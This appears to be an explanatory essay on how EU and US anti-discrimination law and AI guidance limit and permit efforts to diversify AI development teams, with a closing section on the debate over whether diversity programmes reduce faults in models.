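Under Article 95 of the EU AI Act, officials are to help companies draw up voluntary codes of conduct, which may cover "the establishment of inclusive and diverse development teams" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). Recital 165, an explanatory passage quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds "gender balance". Neither requires companies to diversify their teams. None of the 11 changes listed in the guide to the July amendments affects Article 95.

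This division fits the evidence fairly well, since data mattered more than the engineers' gender in the maths-score experiment.

European employment law forbids employers to discriminate by sex, ethnicity or age, with a limited exception for women in jobs where they are underrepresented. Since a 1997 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, national rules may favour a woman over an equally qualified man in such jobs, provided that the employer also considers any reasons specific to him for choosing him instead.

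### What American law and guidance allow

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The closest official advice on teams is in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. GOVERN 3.1 of the framework recommends that decisions about AI risks be "informed by a diverse team", and gives demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds as examples. The recommendation therefore covers both demographic and informational diversity.

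In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, so this change withdraws a recommendation without making anything illegal. A company can still put a statistician, a nurse and a former benefits claimant on the same project.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 generally forbids employers from choosing data scientists by race or sex in hiring, promotion or training, whichever group benefits. In 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of a majority group don't need stronger evidence than anyone else to prove discrimination. Rulings from 1979 and 1987 allow narrow exceptions for temporary plans that correct a marked imbalance, but relying on them now would be a considerable risk.

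Discrimination law limits how a company can act on the argument that lived experience helps people notice bias. A company that believes a Black data scientist would notice more faults in a medical model may not reject a white applicant for that reason, even if the belief is correct on average. It may ask every applicant what they know about unequal access to health care and hire whoever knows most.

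Age-discrimination law also stops a company from preferring 25-year-olds to people aged 40 or over in the hope that younger data scientists will reduce bias. The company can ask for recent training in fairness methods, which a 50-year-old may also have. However, federal law does not let people without a disability sue over a preference for disabled applicants, so an employer could deliberately recruit a deaf designer to work on sign-language translation software.

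*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a worker in a disparate-impact case must first show that a practice harms one group more than another. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the worker can win if the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have served just as well. This approach suits AI because nobody has to prove what an algorithm or its builders intended.

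In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, on the grounds that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their staff by race. That September, the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that handles workplace discrimination, would close its pending disparate-impact complaints. The order could not repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring their own suits against employers. *Mobley v. Workday*, a private case, has continued.

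The retreat from federal enforcement may affect models more than any rule about team composition. A company that expects a federal investigation has a reason to compare its software's selection rates across groups. Without that prospect, it may skip the comparison, particularly since evidence of a gap could help a private plaintiff.

### What an employer can still do

An employer can widen its search without favouring anyone. Suppose a company recruits from two universities and gets 50 applicants, ten of them women. It adds three more, and the total rises to 150 applicants, 45 of them women. If the women and men are equally able, and the company picks the ten best by the same test, it can expect to hire three women instead of two. Reserving interview places by race or sex is riskier, because Title VII also covers who gets an interview.

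A hiring test can measure the ability to find bias. Each applicant might spend an hour with a small dataset in which the company has hidden two faults, such as a badly chosen target variable and a group with too few records. Two people who don't know the applicants' names then score the answers against written criteria. This selects for a skill the company hopes to get from a diverse team, without using anyone's background as a stand-in for it. But it only covers the kinds of fault its designers thought of.

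Public Knowledge's *Diversity in Early Career Tech Policy Roles* (2026) reports that structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, are common among employers in technology policy. Fewer employers consistently hide applicants' names or use scoring criteria.

The law also affects what a company can do to keep its staff. In March 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission warned in guidance against restricting training, mentoring or employee resource groups by race or sex. A company can still lawfully support employee resource groups, as Brown recommends, if anyone may join. It can also publish the criteria for promotion, credit people for their work and act on complaints about sexist colleagues without treating any demographic group differently. These steps address most of the reasons Brown's participants gave for leaving.

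### The dispute over diversity programmes

Opponents of diversity programmes argue that an applicant who loses a job because of race or sex has been wronged, even if the company's average product improves. This objection applies to preferences and quotas, but much less to advertising a job more widely. Programmes can also harm the people they are meant to help. One of the diversity specialists Brown interviewed said that employees from minority groups constantly have to prove they are not a "diversity hire".

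The other objection is that the programmes don't work. Few of Brown's participants spoke confidently about the diversity training they had received, and Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that past efforts have not closed the gaps in how people experience work. But neither study compared similar companies with and without a programme, so the gaps might have been wider without one.

Supporters reply that a company that drops its diversity programmes will lose people who notice harm. Brown mentions Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. Brown says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Either way, Google lost someone with a record of finding serious faults. But the dispute was about her research and how Google handled it, so a diversity programme might not have kept her.

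The supporters' argument holds only if ending a programme changes who works on the models and that change leaves more faults in them. A change in staff is plausible if the programme had improved recruitment or kept people from leaving, but much less plausible if it consisted of an annual training video. Nobody has compared a company's error rates before and after it ended a programme to see whether faults increased.

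A company that has cut its diversity staff could make that comparison now if it kept its old models and test data. It would have to account for everything else that has changed since, including better training data and the use of AI agents to write code.
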